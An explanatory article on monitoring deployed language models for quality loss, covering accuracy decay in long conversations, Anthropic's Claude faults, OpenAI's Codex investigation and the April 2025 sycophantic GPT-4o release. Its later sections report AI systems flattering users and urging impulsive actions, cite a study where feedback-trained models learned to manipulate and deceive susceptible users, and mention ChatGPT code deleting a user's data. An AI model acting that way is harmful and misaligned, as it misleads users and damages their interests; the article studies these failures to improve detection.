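The conversations were 100 turns long and involved tracking something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported events and asked a question with an exact answer, for example how many crates a warehouse now held. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 conversations. All three answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns but about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even when the questions didn't get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current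 state instead of the earlier conversation, their accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

Şenol measured three properties that can be scored without knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at a question give the same answer. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between successive steps of the reasoning. Stability is how similar the wording is across repeated attempts. The table shows the averages for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three.

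| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while accuracy collapsed, and coherence hardly changed. Consistency fell, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed, and it rose between turns 6 and 15. A likely reason is that a model whose earlier replies contain the wrong number of crates can reason from that number without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer each time.

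Şenol then applied five standard drift detectors, including CUSUM and Page-Hinkley. To pass, a detector had to give a warning before one that tracked accuracy directly, keep false alarms rare, and do both for more than one model. None passed. In the full conversations, accuracy began to fall before a detector could establish a baseline. Şenol therefore also tested the detectors on conversations where the model received the correct summary, so that accuracy fell only when the questions became harder. For Gemma, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 16 of the 18 conversations where the questions became harder, but also in three of the 12 where they did not. For Llama, the figures were 11 of 18 and six of 12.

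Part of the problem is that a single conversation contains too little data. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and a detector uses the last 20 turns, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even with every answer correctly marked right or wrong, accuracy has to fall by about 24 percentage points before the detector has an 80% chance of catching the change. Pooling six conversations at the same stage reduces the required fall to about 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to about 5. Pooling doesn't help if the measure rises as accuracy falls, because more data would make the team more confident that accuracy is improving.

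The models in the study are small or old by current standards, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. So the collapse may not occur in current systems on tasks like these. But the reason the measures failed doesn't depend on model size. They compare a model's answers with each other, not with the facts, so they can't detect an error the model repeats.

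Asking an LLM judge for several votes has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues had a small Qwen model choose the better of two answers. Taking a majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to share errors. Convenient measures like these are useful only if they correlate with correctness, which a team can test by comparing them with a random sample of checked answers. In the weighted formula, a measure unrelated to correctness would get a weight near zero, and the estimate would rest on the human labels alone.

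## Claude and Codex: quality losses that averages did not reveal

A measure that averages over all traffic can track correctness well and still miss a fault that affects only a small part of that traffic. This dilution helps explain why Anthropic took a month to fix one fault in Claude in 2025. That autumn, OpenAI saw nothing wrong in the main product figures for its coding agent, Codex, although public complaints were increasing. In spring 2026, Anthropic spent weeks on complaints about Claude Code that it could not at first confirm with its own tests.

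### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software adjustments. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The misrouting fault began on 5 August, when some short requests started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads work across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

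Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August, both on servers with Google's chips. A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other fault sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next token. It came from a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. A workaround had been hiding the bug since December 2024, and Anthropic removed the workaround believing it had solved the underlying problem.

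| Fault | Model | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August |
| Corrupted text | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25–26 August | 4 September |
| Dropped tokens (suspected) | Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 12 September |

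On Opus 4.1 the problem lasted 56.5 hours, according to a status notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Corrupted text continued on Sonnet 4 for five more days. Misrouting was already causing complaints about that model, which may have made the corrupted text harder to notice.

Misrouting affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In practice the routing was "sticky": after a server answered one request, the follow-ups would probably go to the same server. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

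On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, described the problem as affecting a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem added the 30% figure for affected users eight days later. Both are correct, but the share of users better indicates how many people had reason to complain.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Some assumed rates show how little the early misrouting would have changed an overall rejection rate. Suppose users normally reject 8% of the answers they rate, but 50% of the misrouted ones. If *f* is the share of requests affected, the overall rate is

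(1 − f) × 8% + f × 50% = 8% + f × 42%

When misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, the rate rises to 8.3%. At 16% it rises to 14.7%.

For a control limit of three standard errors to pick up the change, the increase has to be at least 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / n), where *n* is the number of ratings. Solving for *n* gives

n = 9 × 0.08 × 0.92 / (f × 0.42)²

Because *f* is squared, detecting a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many ratings. The table applies the formula to three shares that Anthropic reported, including the peak share on Bedrock, the Amazon service that some customers use to access Claude.

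| Where and when | Requests affected | Overall rejection rate | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 8.08% | about 1.2 million |
| Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% | 8.34% | about 59,000 |
| Sonnet 4, worst hour | 16% | 14.72% | about 150 |

Even with this many ratings, the chance of an alarm is only about 50%, because the expected rate barely reaches the limit.

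A team that gets 2,000 ratings a day would need 29 days to collect 59,000, nearly as long as the 30 days the misrouting lasted before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. A company with millions of users can collect ratings faster, but a rise of 0.3 points is still hard to see among weekly swings as large as those in Copilot's acceptance rate.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that users reject 50% of misrouted answers. If the wrong servers still produced answers good enough that users rejected only 16% of them, detecting the early misrouting would take about 1.6 million ratings.

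Dilution matters much less when a team counts a specific symptom that is normally very rare. Suppose stray Thai or Chinese characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. In 10,000 answers, the team would then expect ten cases instead of 0.1. If users rejected half of the affected answers, the overall rejection rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. But a team can only write such a test for a symptom it has thought of, and misrouted answers had no such obvious symptom.

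### Why Anthropic noticed late

In early August, users began to report worse answers, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

Before a release, Anthropic relies on benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks by engineers, and it tries the change on a small group. It now says that it depended too much on noisy evaluations that didn't capture what users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a coding task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of garbled output, and Claude corrects nine out of ten of these errors. About 40% of the tasks would contain an error that a user might notice, but only about 5% would fail, and a test that scores the finished work would record only those failures.

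The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether debugging tools were on. After a long investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Overlapping faults also make repairs harder to confirm. When Anthropic fixed the corrupted text in Sonnet 4's output on 2 September, misrouting still affected the model, so complaints could have continued after a successful repair.

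### Codex: no single large cause

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI's account of its investigation, there was no immediate evidence of a problem in the staff's own use or in top-line product metrics. A group of OpenAI engineers still spent a week doing nothing but thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

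OpenAI found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small problems. One was a bug in the software that restricts the model's output to a required format. The bug could make Codex switch languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean. OpenAI believes it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. With the rates assumed for Claude and one rating per session, a fault of that size would raise the overall rejection rate from 8% to 8.1%. Detecting that increase would take about 600,000 ratings.

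Another problem came from compaction, in which Codex summarises a conversation that has become too long for the model and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance gets worse with each compaction in a session, and the share of sessions with compaction had been rising. Codex's average performance could therefore fall even if it worked as well as before at any given conversation length. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning that advises users to keep conversations short.

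Users also complained that tasks took too long, although OpenAI's figures showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the engineers saw the model retry a task with longer and longer time limits. Average response times may not reflect the added delay, because one task can contain many responses and the user waits for all of them.

The day after OpenAI announced the investigation, it released a new feedback command that let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. User reports became more useful because engineers could now trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI wanted enough feedback to spot an unusual number of complaints about any one type of hardware or cluster (group of servers).

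It also trained models to predict hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using Codex. The inputs included the AI model, the Codex app version, the operating system, the time of day, the cluster, the hardware and the user's subscription. Including them all helps separate their effects. For example, if older hardware handled more of the late-night traffic, when many people are about to stop work anyway, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the low retention to the hardware. A model that accounts for the time of day would compare old and new hardware at the same hour.

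Direct tests on each type of hardware showed slight performance problems on some older machines, and the retention analysis gave this some support. Retention alone would have been weak evidence, because people stop using a tool for many reasons and may keep using a bad one to meet a deadline. Together with the tests, it was enough to justify the easy precaution of removing those machines, which OpenAI did. Tibo gives no figure for how much worse the old hardware was.

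OpenAI also made its system simpler to investigate. It removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of software on or off for some traffic, and planned to remove 80 more. Each flag can double the number of possible configurations, so ten independent flags allow 1,024. OpenAI also began requiring employees to use the same setup as customers.

The investigation ruled out several other possible causes. Tests showed no loss of quality from web search or from two months of changes to the prompt. The engineers also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference. These conclusions depend on the reliability of the tests, and Anthropic's tests had missed real faults two months earlier. There could therefore still be a larger cause that the tests could not measure, though a week of searching by a dedicated team makes this less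 likely.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
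| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss in quality. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but this was weak evidence that they were satisfied, because many people never change a default. The main difficulty was the lack of a comparable group of users, since those who chose high effort probably had harder work or higher standards. Dilution was a smaller problem because the change applied to most of the traffic.

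The deletion bug affected a much narrower group. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, which led to separate complaints.

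Anthropic could not reproduce the bug at first. Its staff were using a version with an unrelated experiment, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. The faulty code had passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes again, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

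The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once.

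Averaging across evaluations can hide a drop like this, just as averaging across traffic does. If one evaluation out of 20 falls by three points and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 0.15 points. A broader set of tests is more likely to include one that detects the drop, but the team still has to look at each result separately.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will gradually release changes that could reduce quality, and more of its staff will use the same version as the public. A gradual release can also serve as an A/B test if Anthropic chooses at random who gets the change first.

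### Evidence from outside the company

Customers had published their own evidence before Anthropic explained the problem. Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that it reasoned less deeply. Unlike a company-wide average, her data let her examine complete sessions, and it covered a much narrower range of work, so less unaffected traffic diluted any change.

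Her evidence on reasoning is harder to interpret than her evidence on editing. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that she dated the decline to the start of the year, two months before the earliest change Anthropic later identified. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, pointed out that the program had started showing less of Claude's reasoning, which did not affect how the model worked. Session files could therefore contain less reasoning even if Claude was thinking as much as before. The display change is less likely to explain why Claude read less code before editing.

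Estimates of the decline also varied widely. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combined defects, security problems and how often Claude completed a task, so it can't be compared with the 3% drop in one of Anthropic's evaluations. Some users also pointed to falling benchmark scores. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that those scores came from different sets of tests, and he saw only limited differences where the tests overlapped.

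Nolan reports that Anthropic's early replies implied that users were largely to blame, and that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. Many users also suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save computing power, which it denies. A steady average was a poor reason to doubt the complaints about quality, since faults of this size can leave the average almost unchanged.

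Some faults may produce no complaints. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude Code directly, but that in an automated process the drop can go unnoticed until several tasks later. Such a process also has nobody to click a rating button, so its failures don't enter the rejection rate.

### What engineers are allowed to read

In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic also said its privacy rules slowed the investigation. The rules limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

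Anthropic's *Data usage* describes how Claude Code collects user feedback. Claude Code sometimes asks users how Claude is doing in the current session, and this survey records only a rating. It may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, which it uploads only if the user agrees. Users can also send a full conversation with the feedback command.

A team may know that ratings have fallen in one part of the traffic but have no conversations from it to read. Organisations with an agreement that Anthropic will store none of their data are never asked to share transcripts. For people who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, the survey still runs, but the feedback command is off by default. Engineers can read only the conversations that people chose to share, so these aren't a random sample.

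Data retention is another constraint. Anthropic normally keeps business customers' conversations for 30 days, and applies the same limit to consumers who don't allow it to train on their data. The misrouting took 30 days to fix. A team that found a similar fault after 30 days would already be losing the earliest examples.

If a team has even a few conversations, reading them can suggest an explanation, though not how many users it applies to. In April 2026 Cherny, writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, described reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. Usage records showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets Claude decide how much to reason on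 each turn, and suggested switching it off. Another user reported a huge improvement, but the one who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. Anthropic's later account doesn't list this feature among the three causes.

Teams can avoid part of the privacy problem by sending their own test questions through the live system. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Dilution affects these tests too. If the router sends 0.8% of test questions to the wrong servers, where accuracy is 40 percentage points lower, overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 points. A team can avoid this dilution by testing each type of server separately, as OpenAI did with its hardware.

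### Comparing answers one by one

A drop of 0.3 points is measurable, but not by comparing two average scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the old and new systems' answers to each question. Only the flips, the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, help show which system is better. If the systems are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other.

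Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 770. If the team treats these as two independent scores, chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in 20. But suppose only 50 answers changed, 40 for the worse and ten for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 40 or more would be for the worse only about once in 80,000 times, so the new version is almost certainly worse. The first calculation wrongly counts the varying difficulty of the questions as uncertainty about the difference between the versions.

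Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried this on open-weight models. Even rerunning the same Llama model changed whether it was right on 1.3% of questions, and changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips went about equally in both directions, so the test correctly detected no drop in accuracy. On a larger Llama model, storing some intermediate results less precisely reduced accuracy by 0.3 points over about 20,000 questions. By the test, such a drop had a 2.5% probability of occurring by chance. This is fairly weak evidence because the researchers tested four modified versions of that model, but the drop is about the size that the early misrouting would cause under the assumptions above.

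They also offer a test for damage confined to one type of task. It compares the most significant drop on any task with the worst drop that chance would typically produce among that many tasks. One compressed version of the smaller Llama model lost only 0.11 points overall. That could easily be chance, which would produce a drop at least that large 21% of the time. For its worst task, the figure was 1.4%. With so many versions and tests, that result could still be a coincidence, but it would justify a closer look at the task.

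Much of the work in this kind of test goes to questions that rarely flip. On a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, nearly half gave the same result in all ten slightly randomised runs of the original model. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions. A team that wants to test every type of server every day could use a shortened set like this, though the score would no longer represent the model's general ability.

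### Counting by segment

The same logic applies to users' ratings. Suppose a team could count ratings for short requests on long-input servers separately. With 20 ratings and a baseline rejection rate of 8%, the limit of three standard errors above the baseline is 26%, so six rejections would set off an alarm. If the true rejection rate in this segment is 50%, the chance of at least six rejections is 98%. While misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, about 2,500 ratings would include 20 from this segment, whereas detecting the fault in the overall rate would take 59,000. The team could also compare segments on the same day, which removes most of the effect of weekends and holidays.

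The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which segment to watch. Five models, four kinds of hardware and ten versions of an app already make 200 combinations. If each has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per day, which is the usual figure for three standard errors, the team should expect

200 × 0.00135 = 0.27 false alarms a day

or one about every four days. That comes to almost 100 investigations a year that find nothing, and engineers may stop taking the alarms seriously.

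The false alarm rate is even higher when calculated from exact binomial probabilities. With 200 ratings per segment per day, the team would get a false alarm about every two days. With ten ratings per segment, four rejections would trigger an alarm, and the 200 segments together would produce more than one false alarm a day.

The team could raise the limit to about 4.35 standard errors, which by the normal approximation would bring false alarms across all 200 segments back to one every two years. A segment where users suddenly rejected half of the answers would still trigger an alarm at once. But in a segment with 200 ratings a day, a rise in the rejection rate from 8% to 14% would take between five and six days to detect, instead of about two days at three standard errors.

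*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of monitoring 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely choices. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the previous day's. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

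Chauvin and colleagues observed the services for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. If the measurements were normally distributed, about 500 checks would exceed a limit of three standard deviations by chance alone, though many would fall in clusters because successive checks share most of their data. The researchers set the limit at 12 standard deviations and also required a minimum absolute change. They found 37 suspected changes. None has been confirmed, because two of the providers they contacted would not give details and two others did not reply.

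This method can detect very small changes to a model, but not whether its answers got better or worse. It also could not have found the deletion bug in Claude Code, because a new one-token request contains no earlier reasoning to delete. Since it takes little compute, it would be most useful to a provider for choosing which servers need a full evaluation.

A team can only compare segments that its software has recorded. OpenAI had to change its feedback command before it could connect complaints to hardware. A breakdown by model, hardware and app version would have helped little with the deletion bug, because the important difference was whether a user had taken an hour's break, which few teams would think to record in advance.

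But Anthropic had just released a change that applied only to those sessions. A team can have the new code mark every request it touches, then compare the rejection rates of marked requests before and after the release. If the team watched ten such changes instead of 200 combinations, a limit of three standard errors would give a false alarm about once in 74 days, by the normal approximation. Marking requests this way would not have revealed the original misrouting, which sent requests to the wrong servers. To find that, the team would have to record which server handled each request.

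## ChatGPT in April 2025: approval held up while behaviour worsened

The faults in Claude and Codex gave users answers they disliked, so a team that looked at the right segment could have seen its rejection rate rise. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. This fault made the model more appealing to users, and those who tested it preferred it.

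### From thumbs to launch

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

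The offline evaluations, which test a model on stored questions before release, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test OpenAI ran on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI tried several candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers from one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

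Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length before a launch, and some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the specific problem before OpenAI decided to launch. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to launch HH because users had liked it.

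The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

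The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against a sycophantic baseline can show which version users prefer, but not whether either is acceptable.

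### Approval of bad answers

A rejection rate should rise when outputs get worse, but sycophancy can make it fall. Suppose a fifth of conversations ask for an opinion on the user's own idea. Users reject 15% of frank answers to such questions, 5% of flattering ones, and 8% of answers in all other conversations. If the model is always frank, the overall rejection rate is

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 15% = 9.4%

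If it always flatters, the rate is

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 5% = 7.4%

A team watching only for a rise in the rejection rate would see a two-point improvement. A second control limit below the baseline, like Target's alert for sudden jumps in its judge's scores, would flag the change, but someone would still have to read the answers to find out what had changed.

Experiments confirm that people tend to like sycophantic answers. In the two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

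Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that people liked the distortion itself, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who choose to rate may differ from other users.

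Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no sign of regret.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with a user whom ChatGPT has persuaded of a conspiracy theory, because that user may stay satisfied for as long as the belief lasts.

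Approval can also fall when behaviour improves. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Coldness may be a real fault, but a team that looked only at approval could have judged GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4o and missed that it was safer.

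### Grading a model with its own training signal

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge the A/B test, which created a separate problem. Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's usefulness and its flattery, and that these vary independently and by equal amounts. If training favours answers rated two points above average, those answers will typically be one point more useful and one point more flattering. An A/B test based on the same ratings will show a two-point improvement, but half of that is flattery. An expert who judged only whether the advice was sound would see a one-point improvement.

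In practice the split could be worse, since flattery is probably easier to learn than good advice. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimises the simplest one, and that OpenAI optimised too hard for user feedback. Based on OpenAI's brief description, he supposes that the company trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used its predictions as the reward.

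Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average rating would be a poor way to detect this, because so few users are affected and those users approve of the responses.

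Training on human preferences doesn't always have this effect. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a model that scores answers for use in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited it to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of bad ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's belief that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the April changes weakened that signal's influence.

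OpenAI's account strongly supports the argument that approval can mislead, since users in the A/B test liked a model that the company withdrew within days. OpenAI is much less certain about what made the model sycophantic. It calls its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI could test the causes directly by retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring its sycophancy each time, but it has published no such comparison.

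The A/B test might still have been misleading if OpenAI had kept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training. Users also returned to HH more often, and OpenAI does not mention return visits as a training signal. If people enjoy flattery, they may come back for it regardless of how the model learned to flatter. A team therefore needs at least one check that doesn't depend on users' approval, and it should not use that check as a reward in training.

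### What users noticed

User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the two days after the launch, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether the share of thumbs-down rose. The written complaints were probably more useful than the clicks, because a complaint could show what was wrong, such as ChatGPT praising a soggy cereal cafe, while a thumbs-down only adds one to a count. Before the launch, the problem was therefore that OpenAI relied on users' average reaction and gave too little weight to what its testers described, more than that it listened to users.

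Monitoring complaints can miss sycophancy too. The March version had been in use for weeks without a rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble was a series of emails to Altman and other executives in March. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. A search for complaints would not have found these emails. At that time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

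OpenAI now also uses people's reactions to decide which conversations to examine. It uses language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one such conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT's code deleted all the user's data.

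Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses mood only as a guide to what deserves a closer look, not as a goal. This avoids rewarding the model for keeping people cheerful. But the search would probably find few cases like those in the March emails, because those users were delighted. To find such cases, a team also has to read a random sample that includes happy users.

### Blocking a launch on a tester's judgement

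OpenAI's most important promise after the rollback was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish the known limitations of even small updates, having said too little about the April one.

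Such a rule will sometimes delay a good model, because testers can be wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how strong an impression has to be or who decides. Lambert thinks researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling, especially when they have so many scores that the scores seem to cover everything.

Testers can often turn an impression into a measurement. If they suspect that a new version praises bad ideas, they could write 50 prompts that describe bad ideas and count how many each version endorses. If the old version endorsed 10 and the new one 25, the difference would probably not be due to chance. This takes perhaps a day, and the team can reuse the prompts to check later versions.

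### The same questions at intervals

Asking a model the same questions every few weeks avoids two weaknesses of user clicks, which can shift when the mix of users changes and which rely on users to judge the answers.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of such a test on GPT-5. Another language model played a user who was, for example, manic or drawn to a conspiracy theory, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge model scored harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as referring the user to outside help. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

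GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both rounds, so a change in the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5's results. OpenAI had probably updated GPT-5 without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues ran these tests through the API, the interface for programmers. When they tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it showed about half as much harmful behaviour as through the API, so a team should run its questions through the product people use.

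A reversal this large is easy to see, but a smaller change could be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) offers a test that also measures its own error. Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model declines resources or influence it doesn't need) and 30 about oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified). Each question comes in six wordings, and the test also includes 35 harmful requests. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers between two versions of the tested model.

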